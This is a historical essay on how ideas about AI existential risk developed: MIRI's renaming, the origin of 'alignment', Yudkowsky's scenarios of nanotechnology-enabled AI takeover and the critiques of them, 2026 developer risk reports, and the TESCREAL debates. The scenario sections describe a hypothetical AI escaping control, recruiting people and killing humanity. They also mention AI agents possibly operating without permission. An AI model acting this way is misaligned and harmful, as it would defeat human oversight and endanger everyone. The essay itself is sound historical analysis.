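On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and web address. Kurzweil had co-founded the university, which taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help hire mathematicians and computer scientists.

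The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. In its market research, researchers had also said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", so MIRI called the new name's vagueness "a feature, not a bug". Its mission stayed the same, but it had handed its conferences to the university and its rationality training to a separate organisation. That February, MIRI described the change as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

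Yudkowsky's supporters don't seem to have minded losing the old name. In the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one commenter passed on a joke that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler, and agreed that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning". Yudkowsky had described this problem in 2007, when he sorted the word's users into three schools. His institute sold its old name to an organisation associated with Kurzweil, the leading figure of a rival school.

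### Superintelligence finds readers

Bostrom had started a book in 2009 about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest. His institute circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and hired two researchers for technical work on AI safety over the next two years. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, according to Ough. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, and that December Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI.

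In 2015 researchers at Bostrom's institute won $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, another new organisation concerned with existential risk. This was nearly as much as Martin's school had given them in its first six or seven years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became the largest donor to MIRI and the main funder of Bostrom's institute, included the Lifeboat Foundation and IEET alongside the Oxford and Cambridge centres in its list of groups working on global catastrophic risks. It also admitted that it did not have a strong understanding of how more funding would reduce the risks.

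Despite the praise from technology executives, many people who worked on AI doubted there was any real science in AI safety, Sandberg recalls. His colleagues responded by publishing at AI conferences, where reviewers could judge their work by the usual standards.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

A new name for the problem helped them reach those researchers. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people cited it. The term spread only after the autumn of 2014. According to a comment in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI was still using "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. That November, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, referred to "the value alignment problem" in a published essay.

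It isn't clear who suggested the name. The commenter remembered Russell proposing it to MIRI earlier in 2014, but when another participant later asked Russell, he said he had not coined it. Both accounts rely on memory, and both could be true if Russell passed on a phrase he had heard elsewhere.

MIRI and Russell wanted a new term because the subject was becoming a research field. Neither liked Bostrom's "control problem", which could suggest a struggle against a machine that already had bad intentions. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to the word "control" in 2000. MIRI shortened Russell's phrase "value alignment" to "alignment". According to the commenter, it dropped "value" because getting an AI to learn human values was only part of the problem, and because "value alignment" might sound like a negotiation between people and machines, each with their own values.

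In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a member who posts as davidad traced the later spread of the term "AI alignment". Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016. A widely read newsletter and an online forum took it up in 2018, and OpenAI and DeepMind also adopted it. Russell himself went back to "control". Davidad concluded that nearly every current use of the term comes at least partly from MIRI.

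In 2000 Leitl had asked Yudkowsky to stop writing "Friendly" because it meant different things to different people, and "alignment" soon had the same problem. Russell used it for giving an AI the right goals. MIRI used it for getting good results from powerful AI by any technical method, including limits on what the AI could do. In MIRI's December 2014 agenda, an aligned system was one that reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016 MIRI was also using the word for a system that served its operators' interests. In this narrower sense, a superintelligence that did exactly what Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers wanted would be aligned.

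## Nanotechnology as the tool of a hostile AI, 2006–2026

In 1999, Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology so that AI could protect people from it. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he drafted in 2006, he treated the two as a single danger, in which a superintelligence would invent the assembler for its own purposes. No one at Zyvex or in a military laboratory would have to invent it first.

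### Why a fast mind would want fast tools

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the claim that physics would allow a mind to run a million times faster than a human one. His reason was that signals travel along human nerve fibres at no more than 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. The faster mind would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years in under nine hours.

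Some people found this reassuring, because a fast mind that depends on human hands can act only as fast as the hands. Yudkowsky asked them to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its members would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. In outline, his argument goes like this:

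1. A superintelligence can think much faster than people, but at first it can act only through slow human machinery.
2. Whatever it wants, it will do better with tools that work at its own speed.
3. Molecular machines would be such tools. Drexler had analysed designs that performed more than a million operations a second, and the machines could multiply using common atoms.
4. Once the AI has them, events happen at its pace, and people have no time to respond.
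5. The AI then rearranges matter to suit its goals. People survive only if those goals take account of them.

Yudkowsky's AI is indifferent to people, but it could still take the last step because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom's paperclip maker had a reason to convert the Earth into factories, and Yudkowsky now described how it might do so.

Yudkowsky imagined the AI going from its first design work to working machines in about a week, which would be more than 19,000 years of its own time if it ran a million times faster than a person. A weakness of this scenario is that thinking can't replace every experiment. If a test takes a day, the AI has to wait about 2,700 years of its own time for the result. Yudkowsky admitted that his route was only something he had thought of himself. He also warned that each added detail makes a story less likely to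 be true, although readers often find a detailed story more convincing.

He also used the scenario to argue that engineers should assume an AI will have absolute power, because this assumption exposes bad designs. If an AI would hurt people with such power, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. This argument doesn't depend on the chemistry, so someone can accept it and still doubt that a superintelligence could build molecular machines in a week.

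The chapter also describes the reverse disaster, in which nanotechnology leads to the AI. A well-meaning international group develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents and builds defences against attack. But the nanotechnology also produces enormously powerful computers, and somebody uses one to create an AI by brute force, without understanding how it works, and everyone dies. In 1999, Yudkowsky had thought that a brute-force AI on nanocomputers was humanity's best fallback if nanotechnology came first. In 2006 he still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but only if the AI was Friendly.

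### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky kept telling versions of this story for years. The best known is in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. In it, an AI gets unwitting people to make its first molecular machines, which lead to "diamondoid bacteria", artificial replicators that run on sunlight and elements from the air. These spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

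Freitas had shown that gray goo, replicators eating the whole biosphere, would give off so much heat that people would probably notice. Machines that only have to kill people can be far fewer. If, for illustration, they needed a milligram per person, eight tons would be enough for eight billion people. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, making them would release 8 × 10^11 joules, about what a large power station generates in thirteen minutes and too little for satellites looking for hot spots to detect.

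Yudkowsky called the story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. He chose nanotechnology because he thought earlier analysis had shown what was physically attainable. If the method in the story would not work, the example does not establish a lower bound, although the AI might still be as dangerous as he feared.

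The essay also uses nanotechnology as an example of a task that nobody can teach an AI by trial and error. Developers can let a program play a game millions of times, but they can't run a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. The AI would have to apply skills learned on safer tasks, and its good behaviour would have to carry over too. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that with existing methods. He argued that developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try", since one failure could kill everyone.

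He also described nanotechnology as a possible means of rescue. He argued that building one safe AI is not enough, because within a couple of years several other groups would be able to build a dangerous one. The safe AI would have to perform a "pivotal act" that stops them. His usual example was sending nanomachines to burn every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He said he was not advocating this, only indicating how powerful the AI would need to be. The example resembles Drexler's 1986 plan, in which the leading power would use its advantage to keep anyone else from catching up, and it raises the same problem of who would authorize the leader to act.

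By 2022 Yudkowsky had lowered his standards a great deal. *Creating Friendly AI* had called for no unrecoverable errors, but he now said he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out such a task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### What happened when chemists tried

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who posts as titotal traced the phrase to a message Yudkowsky posted in September 2021 and found no scientific paper that used it. The nearest real research was on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to put reactive molecules exactly where they should bond.

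Freitas and Merkle had led the Nanofactory Collaboration since the early 2000s. They planned to place a few atoms on diamond, then build complicated structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally construct a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly all the project's published work was theoretical. In one paper, which titotal examined closely, the researchers simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to bond to whatever it carries. titotal compared the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

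The tool was easy to lower, because the new bonds released energy, but hard to pull back without the carbon atoms, which would have less energy if they stayed attached to it. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two loaded tools would also tend to fuse if they touched. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

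This was a version of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. Drexler's answer requires the product to hold the atoms more strongly than the tool does, but in this design the product held them less strongly.

The experiments went worse. The only experimental team was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized Drexler's ideas before joining the project. He told titotal that his group began work on diamond in 2008 and got only a few blurred images of the surface in ten months. Without good images, they couldn't tell whether they had placed an atom. They moved to silicon, where they had more success and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found hardly any work on diamondoid mechanosynthesis after 2013, and no sign that anyone had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond in this way.

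Other approaches had not reached Drexler's goal either. IBM researchers used a microscope probe to spell out their company's name with single atoms in 1990, but Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Most of the work involved moving atoms around on a surface. Researchers had more success with DNA, which they could fold into boxes and flasks, and one group used a DNA device against tumours in mice. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* had found that academics paid little explicit attention to molecular manufacturing, although DNA nanotechnology and the microscopy behind Moriarty's experiments were active fields.

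titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least sixty years away, if anyone ever built one. This was a personal estimate, but the history behind it is good evidence that the problem is much harder than people on the Extropians list had thought. It is weaker evidence about materials other than diamond, which chemists have hardly begun to try. *Grey goo is unlikely* makes a broader case against the scenario on chemical grounds, and the discussion of it returned to Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs something very much like an enzyme.

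### Sixty years at whose rate?

One commenter told titotal that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could do the work in a few years, not how much progress human chemists had made. The commenter put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at all at about 80 per cent, while titotal put it between zero and 10 per cent. They were much closer on other materials. Both gave odds of about 95 per cent or more that some artificial replicator could outdo living things, though titotal had no idea by how much. The commenter also guessed at a 50 per cent chance that somebody would see a powerful nanofactory of some kind, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamondoid.

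Most of the remaining disagreement was about experiments. titotal thought an AI would either have to work at a human pace in human laboratories or wait years for people to build automated ones. The commenter thought a million superintelligences, helped by a cooperative nation, might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

If AI made every part of the research a hundred times faster, titotal's sixty years would shrink to about seven months. But if a tenth of that time consists of experiments that nobody can speed up, the work would still take at least six years. Nobody knows the real fraction. Neither figure accounts for AI's ability to reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones.

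An AI with a whole nation working for it would already be a serious threat. titotal pointed out that if an AI can invent nanotechnology only after defeating humanity, then nanotechnology can't be how it wins. The commenter agreed that this order was possible and had not assumed the opposite.

Yudkowsky, who also took part, said he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond mechanically. titotal replied that this was worse, since covalent bonds already hold together the molecules in every living bacterium. Yudkowsky's point was that engineers might use strong bonds where living things rely on weak ones. That idea is reasonable, but it is much less specific than a diamond machine and so harder for a chemist to test. Weak bonds also have advantages when a machine needs to pick things up and let them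 go.

### Does the argument need nanotechnology?

Defenders of the scenario usually say that it is only an illustration. They argue that an AI that can't build molecular machines will use something else, and that people who fixate on the chemistry have missed the point. This does not contradict titotal, who concluded in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* only that building Drexler's kind of machines would be a poor plan for humanity's adversaries.

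Some of Yudkowsky's readers had long thought the illustration did more harm than good. In *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion from about a decade earlier, one participant compared building molecular nanotechnology to making any Lego structure you like by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. They also suspected that people added nanotechnology to stories about AI because the extra detail made the stories sound more plausible, an effect Yudkowsky had warned against.

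Several people suggested that Yudkowsky use engineered pandemics as his example, because nobody doubts that diseases can kill. He objected that an AI that killed everyone with a disease would lose the people who keep its computers running, so it would first need its own industry to supply power and make new chips. In his scenario, self-replicating machines can both kill people and take over their work.

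Nanotechnology is harder to replace in these scenarios than it first appears, because there are fewer conceivable ways to do without human labor than to kill people. Other participants proposed ordinary robots, or a small human workforce that the AI keeps alive and dependent. Yudkowsky replied that existing robots under a moderately intelligent controller couldn't rebuild a collapsed economy. One critic answered that an AI would not need most of the economy, which exists to feed, house and entertain people. Yudkowsky then granted that a superintelligence could probably do the rebuilding with existing robots.

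The more people automate their factories for their own reasons, the less an AI needs nanotechnology. A scenario without molecular machines is therefore probably more plausible, but it is also slower. People would see the robots and power stations being built, and would have time to notice smaller failures and prepare defences. Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets only one try is strongest if the AI can quickly stop depending on people, and nanotechnology was supposed to explain how it could do so.

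### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky took his case to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book relies less on nanotechnology than the 2022 essay had. Its central story is about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease. Molecular machines appear late, after people have come to depend on Sable. Removing them would change the ending but not the book's main argument, that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

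The book became a bestseller. According to *Book Review*, MIRI thought that the public was tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one, whereas other people who worried about AI preferred a moderate tone that would keep academics and governments listening. Both groups were sincere. Vivid language had backfired before, when some critics treated the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as reason enough to dismiss the danger.

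80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The title expresses a natural complaint about how the scenario has changed. If its defenders can replace any method that fails, no discovery in chemistry or biology can count against them. They often answer that you can be confident a much stronger chess player will beat you without being able to name the moves. This is a fair reply to someone who demands the exact method, but chess players know how strong their opponents are from records of earlier games. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence against the world, so defenders of the scenario need other evidence that intelligence alone would be enough.

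### Drexler's later views

The molecular machines in this scenario were Drexler's idea, but he did not adopt the scenario himself. In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that for years people could discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that this had since reversed: "You can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology."

Drexler proposed treating advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, including improving AI. Such a collection could be superhuman as a whole without being a single agent with goals. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an agent, because step two of his argument starts from what the AI wants. Many other dangers remain in Drexler's model, since people could use the services to make weapons or combine them into an agent.

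Drexler had also changed how he talked about nanotechnology. He now preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing", and told Open Philanthropy that it did not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. He called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. He meant machinery that positions reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares his vision to a very fast 3D printer and contrasts it with swarms that devour everything. Such a printer would still greatly help an army, as he and Phoenix had pointed out in 2004, but it would not escape and multiply by itself.

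### How the early forecasts turned out

The dates Yudkowsky gave in 1999 mostly assumed that each technology would keep developing at its existing pace and that none of the others would arrive first. With that qualification, the record by December 2026 is as follows.

| Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Nanowar | Before 2015 | It has not happened |
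| Adults with brains re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | Nobody has done this |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 | AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| Devices that join a mind to a computer | 2020 | Experimental implants let some paralysed people control computers, but do not make anyone more intelligent |
| People whose brains were modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 | No such people are known |
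| Uploading | 2040 | In 2024, researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain |

The nanotechnology forecast was the least accurate. No molecular assembler had been built by 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's 95 per cent range. He was also wrong to expect nanotechnology before AI, and so wrong about the danger of finishing AI too late, because the two were not in a race.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) used this record against him, reporting that he had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review misstated his forecast, which was that the technology would arrive by 2010. But he had also expected a nanowar before 2015 and given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, so an accurate quotation would have done little to help him.

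Yudkowsky's forecast for AI was more accurate, though how much more depends on the definition of a seed AI. The programs of 2020 could write fluent paragraphs but could not do a programmer's job. By 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research, which is at least part of what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI. His own institute did not build that AI, and its estimate in 2000 that its AI would surpass human intelligence in about 2008 or 2010 was as wrong as his forecast for nanotechnology. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, so his deadline has not passed.

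The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram of a human brain might not be enough for uploading, as Yudkowsky conceded to den Otter. He argued in the 2006 chapter that uploading was unlikely to come before AI, because anyone able to scan and run a brain would already have more than enough computing power to build an AI, and probably a much better understanding of minds. AI has so far come first, as he expected, although its developers built it without understanding the brain very well.

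In his best forecast from that chapter, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which researchers had mature and powerful AI techniques that could not produce Friendly AI without redoing decades of work from scratch. He named neural networks as an example, because nobody could see how they reached their decisions. Today's leading models are neural networks. Researchers can now see some of what happens inside them, but not enough to determine a model's goals. The main dispute in the field is whether developers can make such models safe.

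### What AI developers watch for in 2026

AI companies now publish documents about the catastrophes that their models might cause. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes a 186-page risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in August 2026. It covers three main threats:

- *Misalignment in high-stakes settings.* The model acts against its developers' or users' intentions where the consequences could be serious.
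- *Automated research and development.* AI speeds up the work of making better AI.
- *Chemical and biological weapons.* The model helps people produce them.

Other developers use similar categories. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 also covered nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. None of the three frameworks has a category for nanotechnology.

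Most of this would have been familiar to the Extropians. Bostrom's 2002 list of risks ranked misalignment fourth, as badly programmed superintelligence, and biological weapons fifth, and Good had described the loop of automated research. Only the top item on Bostrom's list, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, has disappeared. This is probably because developers test for help that a model could give somebody soon, and a would-be attacker can find a biology laboratory but not one that makes assemblers. A model that invented nanotechnology for its own purposes would come under misalignment, which covers a model's intentions whatever tools it uses.

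*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still lists nanotechnology, alongside bioweapons and drone swarms, as a destructive technology that rapid AI-driven research might bring. The paper lists this separately from an AI takeover, so the worry is about what people would do with the machines, as it was for Gubrud.

Formal assessments of misalignment are recent. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. They noted that Anthropic's safety policy had so far applied mainly to misuse by people. Outside reviewers now check some of these judgements. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on one model, and METR reviewed two successive versions in its *Sabotage Risk Report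 Opus 4.6 Review* (2026). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR extended the work to AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether they might start operating there without permission.

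## How historians and critics explain these ideas

By 2026, the largest AI companies were publishing reports on dangers that hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists had discussed thirty years earlier. Historians and critics disagree about why the people on those lists thought so much about extinction. Some think they joined a scientific tradition late. Others think they rebuilt a religion, inherited a political outlook, or found a respectable way to promote technologies they wanted. More than one of these explanations could be right, and none of them determines whether the dangers are real.

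### How people discovered extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian who has worked with Bostrom's institute, traces concern about existential risk to the Enlightenment. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, most educated people in Western history assumed that nothing of value could be lost for good. Aristotle thought that people had developed and lost the arts and sciences infinitely often. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. If minds exist everywhere or always come back, human extinction would not permanently destroy anything important.

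Fossils helped to undermine this belief. Medieval scholars took them for "jokes of nature", rocks that imitated animals. The naturalist John Ray saw that some resembled no known species, but insisted that the animals must still live in some unexplored region. Beard and Torres credit Georges Cuvier with settling the matter by showing that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Darwin then made humans one species among others. Moynihan also credits the growth of probability theory, because Thomas Bayes's work let people reason about events that had never happened.

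Beard and Torres write that until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on no plausible way for everyone to die except the eventual running down of the universe. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s Carl Sagan and his colleagues argued that soot from burning cities could block the sun and cause a worldwide famine.

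The argument from future generations is also older than the Extropians. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that, for a utilitarian, human extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people might yet be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Neither relied on uploads or posthumans. Moynihan is therefore right that transhumanists did not invent the fear of extinction or the counting of future lives. His history explains less well why they ranked molecular machines and superintelligence as the greatest risks, when most people who had inherited the same science worried about bombs and pollution.

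Beard and Torres have a better answer to that question. They divide the study of existential risk into three waves:

- The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. It combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total.
- The second grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members accept longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the distant future.
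- The third draws on fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. Its researchers ask what makes societies vulnerable, where earlier ones had mostly traced each disaster back to a single cause.

On this account, the first researchers worried about AI and nanotechnology because they hoped these technologies would make them posthuman. They studied them closely for their benefits and found the dangers along the way. Drexler's book fits this account well, since ten chapters of explanation and promise come before the one on destruction.

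Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive groups, that many scholars belonged to more than one, and that no wave replaced the one before. Their starting date is open to question. They date the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005 instead of 2000, which makes organised work on the subject look like a consequence of Bostrom's 2002 paper. The institute predates the paper by two years, and the Foresight Institute predates it by sixteen. Starting the history with those two organisations would shift some credit from Bostrom's definition to people who feared particular machines.

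### Apocalypse without God

Many critics compare these beliefs to a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others alongside ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. He found people in both who felt alienated from the present world and expected to live in a perfect new one, in better bodies.

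In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, James Hughes, a transhumanist and the executive director of IEET, treated hopes for the Singularity as a form of millennialism, the expectation that a perfect age is coming. Such hopes can move people to act, but Hughes warned that they can also make people fatalistic or convince a small group that it alone can save everyone.

Yudkowsky's early writing has a good deal of this. *The Singularitarian Principles* required that the Singularity have natural causes and that religious motives stay out of the engineering. Yet one of the principles, headed "Apotheosis" (becoming a god), offers everyone the prospect of endless growth. The 1999 plan, in which a few programmers had to finish their work before a deadline or everyone would die, is close to what Hughes warned about.

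Other parts of the comparison with religion fit badly. A religion of salvation normally promises that somebody will be saved, but under Yudkowsky's manifesto a Singularitarian could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity. Moynihan goes further and treats apocalypse and extinction as opposites. The word "apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling, and in most religious versions a god ends the world for a reason, judges the people in it and lets conscious life continue somewhere else. Extinction would be an avoidable accident that reveals nothing, and the rest of the universe would carry on. That description fits gray goo and the paperclip maker well, but it fits poorly with the Singularity as paradise, which was Geraci's main subject.

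How believers respond to failed predictions is a fairer test of faith than how their writing sounds. By the time 2015 passed without a nanowar, Yudkowsky had already repudiated his first design for Friendly AI and no longer thought that an AI with the wrong goals was a gamble worth taking. He had changed his mind in response to arguments, even though doing so did some damage to his reputation. But he still believed that everyone would probably die, though no longer from the cause he originally gave, and someone who suspected him of faith would have predicted that too.

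Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, is untroubled by the comparison to religion. Brennan notes that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make one. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* argues that if religious origins discredit an idea, they also discredit this criticism. It traces the critics' language about millennialism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century, including one about postmillennialism, the Christian belief that the perfect age comes before Christ returns.

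A story's origins may explain why people find it gripping, which is a reason to check the forecasts more carefully. But those origins don't show whether a molecular assembler would work.

### TESCREAL and the eugenicists

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, co-author of the history of the three waves, proposed a political explanation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern movement whose hopes resemble the Extropians', and rationalism is the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

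According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres's paper explains how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. They trace the values behind this goal to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their division of eugenics into two waves. The first tried to change whole populations through breeding. The second, which they connect with transhumanism, relies on technologies that alter individuals or their children. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survived the change of method, and that talk of utopia and extinction excuses the harm that AI systems already do.

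Several of the early writers on extinction were eugenicists, but Harper (2021) complains in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which only artificial wombs had saved civilisation from the high birth rate of its "less desirable members". Julian Huxley, whose word "transhumanism" the movement adopted, predicted in a 1936 lecture that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it took up eugenics. These writers used the fear of extinction to argue for control over births, and a history that presents the discovery of extinction as pure progress should have included them.

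Harper qualifies this by noting that Huxley spoke out against the Nazis' racial programme and that Haldane was a committed anti-imperialist. Harper also calls it "a stretch" to say, as Torres had, that Bostrom's philosophy contains all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2002 paper has a short passage that bears directly on the charge. Among the crunches, the disasters in which human life goes on but nobody becomes posthuman, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures. He suggested that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. Over a long period, humans might evolve to be more fertile and less intelligent. He then gave three reasons not to worry:

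1. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although researchers had not settled whether this meant that people were really becoming more intelligent.
2. Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life.
3. Human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant first.

He added that crunches in general should not play a dominant role in people's thinking.

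The passage shows that a fear the eugenicists had promoted was still respectable enough in 2002 to go on a list of threats to humanity. It does not show that Bostrom wanted anybody to control who had children, since he proposed no measures against the problem and thought it would solve itself. His second reason raises the issue of eugenics again, because critics of human enhancement regard selecting genes for intelligence as eugenics under another name. A choice that parents make freely is very different from forced sterilisation, but it can still express a view about which people are worth having. Bostrom's reasons for fearing nanotechnology and superintelligence do not depend on the passage.

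Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh, who discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), have written that TESCREAL is a conspiracy theory which lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of these philosophies. Brennan concedes that people on opposing sides share some assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly shape the future. An outsider may notice such similarities within Silicon Valley, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres infers a single ideology from these shared assumptions, when people can worry about AI without wanting to settle the galaxy.

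Torres accepted one limit to the thesis in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a piece with the writer R. U. Sirius. Sirius recalled that while editing the transhumanist magazine *h+*, between 2007 and 2010, he mostly heard about life extension and other enhancements, and hardly ever about sacrificing living people for future ones. Torres said that sounded right and pointed to Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential as the source of longtermism. On this account, longtermism came from a few transhumanists and was not a doctrine that most of them held.

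The TESCREAL account is useful for tracing who influenced whom, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all went from the Extropians list to the later movements. But it does not fully explain why companies are building general AI. Researchers were already trying to reproduce human intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the Extropians, and the philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the account ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

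### Did talk of safety serve as a disguise?

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offers another explanation, based on tactics, in her working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023), which calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, the Extropians' hostility to government had become a liability by the late 1990s, so other transhumanists began to present their aims as humanitarian. At first they promised to save lives, and in 2002 the Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation would do more good anywhere else. Later they emphasised catastrophe. She argues that effective altruism then attracted people by promoting malaria nets and introduced the most committed of them to the dangers of AI.

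Gleiberman uses the term "inoculation" for a promoter's admitting a project's faults in advance so that later criticism does less damage, as a doctor gives a small dose of a disease to prevent a serious case. Someone who warns about unsafe AI seems responsible, and listeners may not notice that the speaker assumes people should build AI at all.

Her best document is a strategy paper by Hughes from 2002. He advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to accept that governments must make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He expected this to win them more support. Gleiberman also quotes Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building artificial general intelligence would be a tragedy comparable to its wiping everyone out. And she lists grants from Open Philanthropy:

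| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | General AI, which OpenAI promised to develop safely |
| Irina Conboy | $8.3 million | Slowing ageing by diluting or exchanging blood |
| Ed Boyden's group at MIT | $3 million | Mapping the brain |

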